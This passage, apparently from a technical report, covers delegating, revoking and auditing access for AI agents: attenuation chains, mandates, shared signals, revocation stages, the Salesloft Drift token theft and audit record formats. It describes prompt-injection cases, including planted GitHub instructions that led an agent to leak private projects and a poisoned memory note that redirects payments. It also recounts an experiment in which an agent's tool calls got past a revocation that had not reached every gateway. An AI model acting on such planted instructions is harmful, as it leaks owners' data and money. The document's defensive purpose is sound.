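Because the first agent's name can't change, an untrusted assistant can't conceal its involvement by acting through a trusted billing agent. A company can also give each agent a trust rating, and the token then contains the lowest rating in the chain. The count of agents is less reliable, because it will be too low if an agent forwards its token without requesting a replacement.

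In ordinary token exchange, the `act` field identifies the current actor, but in Raut's draft it always identifies the agent that obtained the original access token. A program written for the older convention could therefore apply its access rules to the wrong agent.

Raut deliberately leaves out details that may change, such as software versions. A service that needs them should use the agent's identifier to look them up in a separate store. For purchasing-01, a lookup at 09:55 could show the new model from 09:38 if the store includes model versions and someone has updated it. A description in a token from 09:35 would already be out of date.

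### Narrowing at each step

An agent should be able to pass on some of its authority but never more than it has. Security engineers call this narrowing "attenuation". In *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, a draft for the IETF's WIMSE group, Reece (2026) asks for a way for any recipient to check the attenuation.

Suppose the manufacturer lets purchasing-01 place orders, and purchasing-01 lets price-checker buy samples. Price-checker then starts a helper to order one of them.

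| Step | Who receives authority | Permitted sellers | Permitted actions | Spending limit | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | purchasing-01 | A, B and C | Read prices, place orders | €5,000 | 12:00 |
| 2 | price-checker | A and B | Read prices, order samples | €100 | 11:00 |
| 3 | Helper | A | Read prices, order samples | €50 | 10:30 |

If *A*₁, *A*₂ and *A*₃ are the sets of requests permitted at each step, the rule is

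*A*₃ ⊆ *A*₂ ⊆ *A*₁.

The sign ⊆ means that every request in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. For seller A to check this itself, each step needs a signed statement that contains the limits and the recipient's public key. When the helper tries to order a sample, it presents all three statements, and the seller does the following:

1. It checks the manufacturer's signature on the statement for purchasing-01 and reads purchasing-01's public key from it.
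2. It uses that key to check the statement for price-checker, then uses price-checker's key to check the statement for the helper.
3. It compares the limits and makes sure that none became wider.
4. It asks the helper to sign an unpredictable number, to prove that it holds the private key for the last statement.

If price-checker had given the helper a limit of €500, all the signatures would still be valid. But the seller could see, without contacting the manufacturer, that €500 is more than price-checker's own limit of €100, and would refuse the order. Reece wants to avoid a call at every request because it adds delay, fails when the other company's systems are down, and shows that company each time an agent uses its authority.

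The seller still has to trust that the first public key belongs to the manufacturer. Reece acknowledges that no technical mechanism can entirely remove this problem when two companies first deal with each other. After that, the manufacturer can use its existing key to sign a new one, so the seller doesn't have to establish trust again each time the key changes.

According to Reece, only the issuer enforces the narrowing in many current systems. The seller would receive a single token with a €500 limit, signed by the manufacturer's server, and would have no earlier limit to compare it with. So it would have to trust the server to have checked every step and kept the same principal throughout. Many sellers may accept this, since the manufacturer's own server has approved the amount.

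The issuer's method also keeps the manufacturer's limits private. In the signed chain, seller A can see that purchasing-01 may spend €5,000, which it could use in a negotiation.

The companies also need a shared vocabulary for permissions. A program can compare €50 with €100 directly, but it needs a rule to determine that "order samples" is part of "place orders". Tulshibagwale and colleagues allow a company's internal permissions to use completely different wording from the permissions it gives outsiders, so a recipient may be unable to compare the two.

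Narrowing each permission doesn't cap the total either. Purchasing-01 could start 60 sub-agents and let each spend €100. Every step would obey the rule, but together the sub-agents could spend €6,000, which is €1,000 more than purchasing-01 itself may spend. To prevent this, somebody has to keep a running total across all the sub-agents and sellers.

### Authority across companies

A seller that receives an order from an unfamiliar agent needs to know whom the agent represents. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes a credential that lets the seller verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the action. The credential builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for logging in. It contains the agent's identity and properties, its permissions, information about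 the user, and signatures.

South and colleagues give the example of an agent that books a flight. A user could paste a credit card number into the prompt and tell the agent to stay within a budget, but the limit would then depend on the model following instructions. They would instead have the booking service store the card and enforce the limit, which would stay the same if the agent's model or prompt changed.

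A service can also learn about the agent's weaknesses from the credential. In another example, a doctor uses a text-only agent to suggest a diagnosis, and the agent misses the evidence in a video. If the credential had listed video as a format the agent couldn't process, the medical portal could have asked a person to review the recording.

Reece adds that a service has to check the rights of both the agent and its principal. Suppose a supplier's website holds invoices for hundreds of customers. Purchasing-01 may read invoices there, but the manufacturer is entitled only to its own. If the site checks only what the agent may do, an attacker could trick purchasing-01 into fetching a competitor's invoices. If the agent instead had all of an employee's rights, anyone who took it over could do whatever the employee could.

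For some actions, such as large payments, Reece also requires a person to approve the exact action just before the agent takes it. A sub-agent must not be able to remove this requirement, and a service that can't interpret it must refuse the action. The approval must cover the details of the action and work only once.

These are requirements for a future design. Reece finds no widely deployed mechanism that lets one company check a whole chain from another company in this way without contacting that company, and also supports revocation and joint audit records.

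The requirements also assume that an agent can get access only by presenting its token. If purchasing-01 could use a browser in which an employee was already logged in to the seller's site, it could place an order there without presenting its token.

### Authority tied to a task

The manufacturer can also attach authority to a task, much like the earlier permission to pay a single invoice. For example, an employee could sign a statement, called a mandate, that permits the purchase of 2,000 cardboard boxes from one seller before noon for at most €1,200.

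None of the seven changes can raise the limit. Even if an attacker took full control of purchasing-01, the most that could be lost under the mandate is €1,200, as long as the seller accepted it only once. Single use also helps with the restart at 09:52, since two copies with the same mandate couldn't both use it.

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a system based on such mandates. It uses passkeys, the private keys that many people already use to log in to websites. A phone or computer stores the passkey and uses it after its owner approves, for example with a fingerprint. An autonomous agent can't provide a fingerprint each time it needs access, so the system gives the agent its own keys, and a person signs the mandate with a passkey.

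The mandate contains:

- the agent's key and how well the hardware must protect it
- the services and actions that the agent may use
- the actions that need fresh approval from a person
- whether the agent may pass on its authority
- an expiry time

A separate program, the authenticator, holds the agent's keys in secure hardware, with a different key for each service. Before it signs a request, it checks that the mandate permits the action. The harness takes the service's address from the network connection, so a model that has read planted instructions can't obtain a signature for one site and use it at another. The service then also checks the mandate.

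This design would work well for purchasing-01's payment tool. When the agent added the tool at 09:21, it would have no key for the payment service. To register one, an employee would have to read a plain-language version of a new mandate and sign it. An employee would therefore decide whether purchasing-01 could spend money, even though nobody had compared its tools with an approved list.

The memory note, tool description, prompt and model could all change under the same mandate. In Ganesan's example, an agent that moves from a laptop to the cloud receives a new key and a mandate no wider than the old one. The old key stays on the laptop.

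The price-comparing sub-agent's authority depends on how purchasing-01 starts it. Ganesan defines an agent as the process that runs the model and everything that process starts, so a sub-agent that this process starts would share its parent's authority. A separate agent would need a child mandate, which can't add services or actions, last longer than the parent mandate, or allow weaker protection for the key.

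Ganesan uses a 2025 incident to show what a mandate could prevent. Someone planted instructions in a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An agent that read them opened private projects and published their contents. It could do this because one token gave it access to every project its user could reach. Ganesan predicts that a mandate covering only named projects would have limited the damage, but has not yet built the system.

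Such a system would have to replace many fixed credentials. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth.

A service can also ask for approval of a single operation. Under a proposal to the IETF, a payment service could respond to purchasing-01's request with a challenge. The agent would take the challenge to an authorisation server, which would obtain any approval needed and issue a transaction token for that payment. The agent would then present the token to the payment service. This would protect a payment even if the manufacturer hadn't written a detailed mandate.

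### What a mandate can't limit

A changed agent can still misuse a valid mandate. Suppose that, because of the note from 09:06, purchasing-01 pays one seller €1,190 for boxes that cost €800 elsewhere. The order is within the limit, so it passes every check, and the manufacturer overpays by €390. Ganesan and Reece acknowledge such misuse, and Reece leaves defences against it to other work.

Fresh approval could catch some bad orders, because the employee would see the exact purchase before it went ahead. To avoid the careless clicking that Fisher warns about, Ganesan limits approval to actions listed in the mandate. Ganesan notes that researchers still need to test whether people read such requests carefully.

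Turning an open-ended task into limits is also hard, and Kasselman and colleagues don't specify how to do it. South and colleagues propose a method for turning instructions in ordinary language into rules that people can inspect. That should work for "spend no more than €1,200", but there is no obvious way to translate "keep the warehouse stocked at a good price" into such rules.

The manufacturer could approximate it with a list of sellers and a monthly budget. If it normally spends €20,000 a month but sometimes needs urgent supplies, it might set the budget at €30,000. In an ordinary month, purchasing-01 could then waste €10,000 without exceeding its authority.

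## Revoking access when the agent has changed or multiplied

Suppose an employee at the manufacturer reads purchasing-01's memory at 09:55, finds a stranger's bank account in the 09:06 note and wants to stop the agent. The employee needs to revoke its access, which means withdrawing its credentials and permissions before they expire. By now purchasing-01 has a certificate and permission to pay invoices. A second copy may still be running on the old machine, and the price-comparing sub-agent has its own token. The employee is unlikely to have a single command that revokes access for all three.

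### Four things to revoke

| What the employee wants to revoke | What reaches it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| A credential, such as a stolen token | A revocation list, a status check or expiry | The agent, which can apply for another credential |
| A permission, such as paying invoices | A changed rule at the payment service, or a cancelled token or mandate | Sub-agents with tokens from before the change |
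| A configuration that turns out to be unsafe | Removal of its hash from the approved list | Agents whose credentials contain no hash |
| All copies and descendants of an agent | A shared parent record that an administrator can disable, and a command to stop each process | Copies and sub-agents with separate credentials or open sessions |

Credentials are the simplest to revoke because each one usually has its own number. The effect of revoking a permission depends on where the rule is stored. If the payment service looks up its own rule for purchasing-01 at every request, deleting that rule stops both copies at once. If the permission is written into a token, it stays there after the rule changes.

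Access is harder to revoke when a configuration turns out to be unsafe. Automatically refusing access when a hash changes doesn't help, because the configuration is the same as when it was approved. When Koi discovered that version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp copied emails, an agent approved with that version would still have matched its approved hash. Its operator would have had to search the stored manifests for every agent that used the package, which isn't possible with only a single hash of each manifest. The 09:06 note is harder still to deal with, because none of purchasing-01's credentials depend on its memory. The employee has to delete the note and check whether other agents read the same memory store.

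An administrator can revoke access for an agent's copies by disabling their whole Microsoft blueprint, but this also shuts out the healthy agents. Sessions already open may continue, as they do when a customer archives an agent on Anthropic's platform.

### Lists, status checks and expiry

To revoke purchasing-01's certificate, the certificate authority adds its serial number to a list, signs the list and publishes it. The payment service downloads the list from time to time and rejects any certificate whose number is on its latest copy. If it downloads the list once an hour, the service could accept a revoked certificate for nearly an hour, which is about as long as purchasing-01's certificate lasts.

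Revocation lists can be compact. In one common design, each credential has a fixed position in a row of bits, and the issuer revokes a credential by changing its bit from 0 to 1. A list for a million credentials takes up 125 kilobytes before compression.

In a status check, when the agent presents a token, the payment service asks the issuer whether the token is still active and what it permits. OAuth calls this introspection. The service has to ask about tokens it can't read. Other tokens carry a signature that the service can check without contacting the issuer, but then it may never find out that a token has been revoked.

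With status checks, revocation can take effect almost immediately, but each request needs an extra call, and someone has to decide what happens when the issuer doesn't answer. If the payment service refuses the request, a fault in the manufacturer's token server stops all the manufacturer's agents from paying. If the service accepts the request, an attacker who can block the call can keep using a revoked token.

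Expiry requires no message, but access continues until the next renewal is due. The choice of method often depends on what the company already uses. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, rates revocation as manual and irregular for fixed API keys, and as dependent on the deployment for OAuth tokens.

### Shared signals

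The issuer can also tell other companies about a revocation as it happens. The OpenID Shared Signals Framework is a standard way to do this, and the OpenID Foundation (2025), which also maintains OpenID Connect, approved its final version in September 2025. The OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* page explains that the sender and the receiver first agree on which types of event to share. For purchasing-01, the process could then run like this:

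1. At 09:55 the employee ends the agent's session on the manufacturer's identity server.
2. The server writes a message with a unique number, the session and the type of event, and signs it. It may add a reason and the time of the revocation.
3. The server sends the message to the payment service, or the payment service collects it at its next regular request.
4. The payment service checks the signature and acknowledges the message.
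5. It ends its own session with the agent and discards any stored tokens and decisions.

Kasselman and colleagues forbid using cached decisions after such a message and require enforcement "without undue delay", but they don't set a time limit in seconds. The February draft of an interoperability profile from the OpenID Foundation (2026) also requires the sender to produce a test message on request, so a receiver can check that the connection works before needing it.

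*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the events. In one of its examples, the server issued the message 168 seconds after the session ended. A payment service that received it could use the session's end time to look for payments it had accepted during the delay.

A message can also cover several sessions by describing what they have in common. One that named purchasing-01 and the manufacturer could end the sessions of both copies that may be running after 09:52, but it would not end price-checker's session, because price-checker has its own identifier.

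The profile has eight types of event, including a revoked session, a changed credential and a device that no longer complies with company rules. None is for a new prompt, model, tool or memory. The manufacturer could report a higher risk level for purchasing-01 and give the payment tool as the reason. If the agent's token contained a manifest hash, the manufacturer could also report that the hash had changed. But the payment service might not support either event. The July 2026 draft of the OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) describes uses for only the three types listed above.

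Two companies can define their own events. An example on DZone, a website for programmers, defines one event for unusual agent behaviour and another for attempts to gain more access. Such events work only between partners who have agreed on what they mean and how to respond to them.

### How long access can outlast revocation

Revocation at the start of a chain of agents may take hours to reach the end. Suppose purchasing-01 gets a token at 09:00 and the manufacturer withdraws the agent's authority at 09:01. The servers that accept and exchange its tokens check only signatures and expiry times, so they continue to honor them. If each agent passes on its access just before its own token expires, and each new token lasts an hour, every handoff extends the access by almost an hour.

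| Holder | Token issued | Token expires | Expiry if no token may outlive its parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| purchasing-01 | 09:00 | 10:00 | 10:00 |
| price-checker | 09:59 | 10:59 | 10:00 |
| Helper | 10:58 | 11:58 | No token, because price-checker's expired at 10:00 |

The helper can act until 11:58, which is 2 hours and 57 minutes after the revocation. In general, if each token lasts *L*, a chain of *n* tokens can outlast revocation by almost *n* × *L*. If no token may expire later than its parent, the limit is *L*, however long the chain.

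That rule is easy to apply because a server only has to compare two expiry times. But a token issued to price-checker at 09:59 would last only one minute, so the sub-agent would soon have to stop and request another.

A server could instead check at each exchange whether purchasing-01's authority has been revoked. It would then issue no new tokens after the revocation, and any issued earlier would expire within an hour. But news of the revocation has to reach the server, which is harder when another company issues the next token. Surapani and colleagues list how quickly partners learn of a revocation as an open problem.

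Stored decisions add to the delay. If the payment service last checks the helper's token at 11:57 and reuses the result for five minutes, it could accept requests until 12:02 unless it also discards the result when the token expires. A service that makes status checks but stores the answers can be out of date in the same way.

An accepted action may take effect even later. If the payment service accepts an order at 11:55 to transfer money at 18:00, the transfer no longer depends on a token, so somebody has to cancel the transfer itself to stop it.

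These delays begin only when somebody decides to revoke access. The false bank account had been in purchasing-01's memory for 49 minutes before the employee found it.

### When a revocation is complete

The employee will also want to know whether the revocation has worked. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides revocation into six stages. Gateways check the agent's tool calls, as in Zhou's system.

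| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sender has put a signed message in its queue |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the message |
| C3 | The receiver has checked and stored the message |
| C4 | Every gateway on an agreed list has blocked the access and confirmed this |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect through those gateways during an agreed period |

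They count a revocation as complete only if C0, C4 and C5 all hold. The stages in between show progress but can't establish completion. To prove this, they compare two cases with identical records up to C3. In the first, every gateway blocks the agent. In the second, one gateway never receives the revocation and lets a call through. Anyone who sees only these records has to give both cases the same verdict, so "complete" would be wrong for the second.

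They then produced this fault on 16 rented machines. Keycloak, an open-source program for managing logins, sent revocation messages to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. The researchers cut only the link between the second receiver and its gateways. That receiver kept acknowledging and storing messages, so Keycloak had no sign of a problem. Of the 225 test calls, 112 went to the second receiver's gateways, which let them all through, and each of those calls created a file or a database entry. Once the link was back, the gateways refused all 225 calls. The result was the same in all 30 rounds, and in 30 more on a second set of machines.

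In this set-up, 49.78% of calls got through because the second receiver controlled half the gateways, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often revocation fails in real companies.

A further test used an existing AI agent on ten tasks involving files and databases. The researchers revoked its access after its first tool call, before it had seen the result. In 20 runs with working gateways, the agent attempted 31 more calls, and the gateways refused them all. In 20 runs with the fault, it made 344 more calls. All of them went through, making 145 changes to files or databases. The agent used gpt-4.1-mini and rarely completed its tasks, so a better agent might have done more with the same access.

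The sender wouldn't automatically resend the message, because it treats an acknowledged message as delivered. Liu, Yu and Zhang suggest keeping the message open until the gateways have confirmed. They also simulated a separate repair route for 1,000 gateways. With 20% of normal delivery suppressed, 0.9 calls per gateway were wrongly allowed when using this route, compared with 51 when gateways regularly read a shared log. With 50% suppressed, the route needed more messages than the researchers' limit allowed.

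Another approach is heartbeat expiry, which they cite from work by Saurabh Deochake. A credential expires unless a regular signal renews it, so a gateway that loses contact soon stops accepting it. This would have closed the gap in the experiment, but a network fault would also stop agents that had done nothing wrong.

A revocation covers only the gateways on the agreed list. If purchasing-01's old copy had a direct connection to a seller's site, it could keep ordering there after the revocation was recorded as complete.

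### The Salesloft Drift tokens

In August 2025, two companies had to revoke tokens for Drift, an AI product, across hundreds of customers. Companies put Drift, which SC Media describes as an AI chat agent, on their websites to talk to visitors. Its maker, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that gave Drift access to customers' records in Salesforce, a widely used sales and support system.

According to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, attackers entered Salesloft's development platform between March and June and stole such tokens. SC Media reports that they used the tokens against more than 700 organisations. One was the internet company Cloudflare, whose account (Cloudflare, 2025) gives several of the dates below. The other dates come from *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* by Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025)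 and from CPO Magazine.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–17 August | Attackers explore Cloudflare's Salesforce records and copy its support cases |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 23 August | The two companies notify Cloudflare |
| 25 August | Cloudflare disables the Drift account and revokes its client ID and secrets |
| 28 August | Google revokes the tokens for Drift's email connection |
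| 3 September | Salesloft has replaced all the client keys it manages centrally |

The revocation on 20 August came too late for Cloudflare. The last copying job had run three days earlier and taken just over three minutes. Delivering the revocation faster wouldn't have changed this, because the delay was in detecting the theft.

Short-lived access tokens might not have helped much either. Salesloft and Salesforce also had to revoke refresh tokens, which let a program obtain new access tokens without asking the user again. Someone who steals a refresh token can keep renewing access until the token expires or is revoked.

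The first revocation was also too narrow. Salesloft initially believed only customers with the Salesforce connection were at risk. Eight days later, Google's investigators confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for the email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Larsen and colleagues then advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially stolen.

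Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the text of the stolen support cases and replaced them all, although it saw no suspicious use of them. Revoking Drift's tokens would not have disabled these.

Another AI company was slow to discover that tokens had been stolen. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) reports that Context, which makes an AI tool, had an intruder in its systems in March. In April, Context announced that the intruder had probably taken OAuth tokens too. It had learned this partly from Vercel, a web-hosting company that the breach also affected.

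### What should trigger a revocation

In the Drift case, the reason to revoke was clear as soon as anyone knew of the theft. A changed agent is a harder case. Surapani and colleagues list several triggers for revocation:

- the task ends or someone cancels it
- the agent loses a tool
- its prompt or model changes
- someone poisons its memory
- a credential leaks
- the agent makes unusual calls, or a monitor detects planted instructions

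They treat new tools, changed tool definitions and delegation to sub-agents as separate reasons to approve the agent again or adjust its permissions. Following this literally would interrupt purchasing-01 five times between 09:14 and 09:45. The note from 09:06 would count as a reason only after somebody judged it to be poisoned. Neither list includes the restart.

Five interruptions in 31 minutes would be hard to justify if most of the changes were harmless. The list is more useful as a set of reasons to review the agent. If the model changes, it might be reasonable to suspend purchasing-01's permission to make large payments until somebody has tested the new model, but let it keep reading invoices.

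Surapani and colleagues also propose four states for an agent: registered, active, suspended and retired. Suspension suits the employee at 09:55, who has a strong suspicion but hasn't finished investigating. Retirement ends the agent's access for good but keeps its record, which deletion might destroy.

### Returning under a new name

Suppose a seller blocks purchasing-01 after a series of false orders. The manufacturer could register the same model, prompt and tools as purchasing-02, with a new identifier and a new key. Even the hash would be new under Goswami's design, because it includes the agent's ID. The seller's block would therefore not match purchasing-02.

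The seller could block the manufacturer instead. This works if credentials identify the company and setting up a new company is harder than registering a new agent. It also shuts out the manufacturer's other agents, including any that have behaved well.

Comparing the two agents' parts would catch an exact copy, but a trivial edit to the prompt would defeat the comparison. Two unrelated companies that bought the same ready-made agent could also look like one company.

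A seller could also give every new agent a low limit, such as €500 in orders during its first month. But a company could still register 20 agents and order €10,000 of goods, so the limit has to apply to the company as a whole.

Under Google Cloud's rule, a replacement agent inherits no permissions. This is useful inside a company because someone has to grant the permissions again, but it does little to protect the seller if that person wants the agent back.

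Some agents never had a registration to revoke. These shadow agents, as Surapani and colleagues call them, may run on an employee's own access or on a shared key. Surapani and colleagues warn that burdensome registration encourages people to create them, which is a reason to keep re-approval easy for honest owners. For example, the manufacturer might remove the false note and want purchasing-01 back at work the same morning.

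### Stopping halfway through a task

Revocation can cause harm if it interrupts an agent at the wrong moment. Suppose purchasing-01 has just paid an invoice for €1,200 but hasn't yet recorded the payment in the manufacturer's accounts. If its access ends then, the invoice still looks unpaid, and a replacement agent may pay it again. The payment service can prevent this by accepting only one payment for each invoice number.

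A token's expiry can cause the same problem without anyone deciding to stop the agent. Surapani and colleagues point out that a token may expire partway through a task, and the agent then needs new authorisation from a server that may have no record of what the task was for.

Liu, Yu and Zhang describe three ways to handle a live task. The program that coordinates the work can pause new tool calls until the gateways have confirmed the revocation, send each call through an immediate check, or end only the affected parts of the task. They don't recommend one policy for every case. For payments, a pause seems safest, since a late payment usually costs less than a payment to a thief. But an agent that controls a cooling system might need to keep running until a person takes over.

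Revoking access broadly also creates work elsewhere. Cloudflare disconnected every outside program from Salesforce, not just Drift, and then had to reconnect them with new credentials and stricter controls.

The employee could let purchasing-01 finish or cancel its own orders, but the agent would be making those decisions with the false note in its memory. A safer sequence would be:

1. Tell the payment service to refuse new payments from purchasing-01 and its sub-agents.
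2. Hold any transfers that the service has accepted but not yet sent.
3. Stop the agent on both machines, along with price-checker.
4. Compare the agent's log with the payment service's records and finish or reverse each order by hand.
5. Remove the note, and give the agent a new credential once someone has approved its current configuration.

The employee should also start the agent with a fresh log. The old one may still contain the supplier's page from 09:06, and purchasing-01 could copy the same bank account into its memory again.

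## Records that show which configuration acted

A month later, the manufacturer's accountants find another odd payment from the same morning and want to know why the agent made it. The payment service's log has one line for it: purchasing-01, 09:54, €1,200, accepted.

An investigator could compare the logged time with the list of that morning's changes, but that would not establish which configuration acted. The operator edited the prompt at 09:30, but a session that was already running may have kept the old one. The provider introduced a new model version at 09:38, but a safety filter may have sent this request to a substitute. Two copies may have been running after the restart at 09:52, and either could have made the payment. The harness may or may not have retrieved the 09:06 note. With two possibilities for each of these four points, as many as 16 configurations fit the same log entry.

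Bradshaw (2026) imagines a similar case in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*. A company lets a procurement assistant use an existing account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find that the assistant has placed orders outside company policy and changed suppliers' bank details. The investigators have chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs, but none of these explains the orders on its own.

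### What a fuller record would contain

A more useful record of the 09:54 payment might look like this, with invented values:

```
time            09:54:12
agent           purchasing-01, copy started at 09:52
action          pay invoice 4471, €1,200
trace           restock-88, step 31, follows step 30
model           version named in the provider's reply
system prompt   version 7, hash 5be0…
tools           manifest hash c29a…, payments 2.0
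memory          notes sent with this call: 81d4…, f07b…
delegation      manufacturer > purchasing-01
authorised by   employee 212 at 09:22, up to €5,000
```

The memory line covers only the notes the harness sent to the model for this call, because a note left in storage couldn't have directly influenced the reply. The delegation line rules out the price-comparing sub-agent. The last line identifies the decision that let purchasing-01 spend money.

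Recording a hash of the system prompt instead of its full text keeps the records small. For an agent that makes 10,000 calls with an 8,000-character prompt, full copies would take up 80 megabytes, while hashes would take up about 640 kilobytes. But the operator has to keep one copy of each version of the prompt. If the operator overwrites an old version, an investigator can use the hash to check a guess at the wording but can't recover the text from it.

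Even a complete record doesn't prove what caused the payment, but it lets the investigator run the same call several times with the 09:06 note and several times without it, if the model version is still available. If the agent pays only when it has the note, the note probably caused the payment.

Some agents already supply part of this information. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) discusses how to tell whether an action in CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, came from an engineer or an agent on the same laptop. Programming agents usually pass a session ID to the tools they start, as `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID` in Claude Code and `CODEX_THREAD_ID` in Codex. A login service can put this ID in the agent's token, and a new AWS feature can copy it into the log. An administrator who finds a storage folder missing can then look up the conversation in which an agent deleted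 it.

This works because, as Steele notes, agents generally don't try to hide. A session number doesn't identify a configuration, because the model, tools and memory can all change within one session.

### Records from the user, the agent and the service

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a way to combine records from several companies. In its example, a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To claim a refund, the user needs to know which of the three agents made the mistake.

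Under the proposal, the user's software records requests and approvals, and each agent records its actions and any authority it passes on. A service such as the airline's booking system records each request as it arrived, not as the agent described it. All the records contain the same trace number, which travels with the requests, and each record also contains the number of the event that led to it. An auditor can follow these numbers back from the ticket to the user's original words. If the user's agent asked the agency for the cheapest fare and the agency's agent asked the airline for business class, the auditor can see that the agency made the mistake.

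The design logs each permission change in a separate type of record, which contains the old permission, the new one, who changed it and why. By reading these records in order, an auditor can work out what an agent was allowed to do at any moment. For purchasing-01, they would show permission to search and read from 09:00, and permission to pay from the time somebody approved it.

The draft's sample records show how useful this could be. All three have the same trace number:

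| Time | Type of record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Action | agent-42 creates a calendar event for user-123, with permission to write to the calendar |
| 10:01 | Delegation | agent-42 lets agent-sub-1 send email until 10:30 |
| 10:02 | Change of permission | user-123 extends the permission from reading the calendar to reading and writing |

If these records come from a single run, agent-42 wrote to the calendar two minutes before the user allowed it to. It also gave its sub-agent permission to send email, though no record shows that agent-42 had that permission itself. Kühlewind and Birkholz include the records only to illustrate the format, so these are probably mistakes in the examples. But an auditor who saw only the first record would have found nothing wrong, because it lists the permission to write as valid.

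The draft covers only investigations after the event. Using the same records to stop an agent while it works is outside its scope.

### Configuration facts that neither draft requires

AIMS, the identity system that Kasselman and colleagues describe, has its own list of minimum audit fields. The table compares the July draft (IETF, 2026) with the sample records above.

| Fact | AIMS minimum | Sample records of Kühlewind and Birkholz |
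|---|---|---|
| Agent's identifier | Required | Included |
| Person or system it acts for | Required if there is one | Included |
| Action and its target | Required | Included |
| Number that links related events | Required | Included, with the preceding event |
| Other agents in the chain | Not required | Included |
| Changes in permission | Revocations and other responses, with their cause | Old and new permission, with the cause |
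| Assessment of the agent's state | Required if it influenced the decision | Absent |
| Model version, system prompt, tool versions and memory | Not required | Absent |

The investigator would learn from either set of fields that purchasing-01 paid the invoice and on whose behalf, but would be able to rule out few of the 16 possible configurations.

An AIMS record could still include configuration through the posture assessment, but if the manufacturer last examined purchasing-01 at 09:00, a record from 09:54 could correctly cite that assessment and omit all seven changes. The IETF draft calls for companies to keep versions of their access policy, so it is odd that it has no similar rule for the agent's instructions.

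Kühlewind and Birkholz allow a record to include remote attestation evidence of what was running and in what configuration. This evidence is optional, but an auditor may record its absence as a relevant fact. Their interaction records can also include prompts and, if the provider reveals it, the model's reasoning. The exact format is one of several specifications still to be written.

Leaving configuration out keeps the formats simple and suitable for other kinds of software. Kühlewind and Birkholz want theirs to work for complex software in general. Still, a model version and one hash for each part of the configuration would add only a few hundred characters to a record, which seems worthwhile for a program that can change its own tools.

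### A declined request and a session in November

In *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (May 2026), Kühlewind asked other IETF participants to comment on a charter for a working group on agent audits. The architecture relies heavily on existing IETF work, including OAuth, WIMSE and remote attestation, and mainly adds the records that link them.

Kühlewind also requested a "birds of a feather" session, where participants discuss whether a topic needs a working group. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, and there is no reason in the history of *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026). Three of the five such sessions at that month's meeting were about AI agents (IETF, 2026), so the subject itself was not unwelcome.

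A session took place at IETF 127 in November, and Flanagan mentions it among the meetings there on digital identity. According to the IETF agenda, the chairs ruled out presentations of specific solutions. They scheduled three use cases and half an hour to discuss the scope and charter, followed by questions to the room. The outcome was still unclear in early December. In September the architecture was an individual draft, meaning no working group had adopted it.

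### What a tamper-evident log proves

The IETF draft requires audit records to be tamper-evident, meaning that anyone who checks them can detect later changes. A common method is for each entry to include a hash of the previous one. If someone changes €1,200 to €120 in entry 31, the hash stored in entry 32 no longer matches.

That person could also recalculate every hash from entry 32 onwards, and the false log would then be consistent. To prevent this, somebody outside the company has to hold a copy of the latest hash made before the tampering. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose a transparency log, a register in which entries can be added but not changed or removed. Its operator issues a signed receipt for each record. The manufacturer then can't deny that the record existed in that form, or show different versions to different auditors.

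A receipt doesn't prove that the record is true. If purchasing-01's harness reported the hash of the old prompt at 09:54 while using the new one, the transparency log would contain a false hash that nobody could alter. The manufacturer could also change a record before registering it. With hourly registration, it would have until 10:00 to change the 09:54 record.

Omissions from a log are harder to detect than changes to it. A gap in the numbering reveals a deleted entry, but not an action that the harness never recorded. Separate records kept by the services the agent used help investigators find these unrecorded actions. If the payment service has 41 payments from purchasing-01 and the agent's log has 40, one is missing from the log.

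This comparison works only for events that both sides can observe. The payment service never receives the agent's prompt or its notes, but the model provider does, because the harness sends them with every call. If the provider recorded a hash of each input and the version of the model that replied, an investigator could check most of the configuration against a source outside the manufacturer's control. Neither draft requires this, and many customers might object to it.

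Kühlewind and Birkholz also allow a lighter-weight arrangement in which each agent keeps its own records and sends copies to the agents it deals with. They acknowledge that this requires more trust in the agents' operators. Even the full design doesn't help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if everyone involved colludes.

### Tying a record to the machine

The harness writes the agent's record, so a tampered harness can write a false one and sign it correctly. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) compares such a record to a logbook written by an aircraft's own crew. The paper proposes adding something closer to a flight recorder, which the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens.

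The method combines a signed record of an action with remote attestation:

1. The agent's software records the action, who authorised it and the outcome.
2. A verifier sends an unpredictable number.
3. The software hashes the outcome together with this number.
4. The machine's security chip signs the result along with its measurements of the software and the model.

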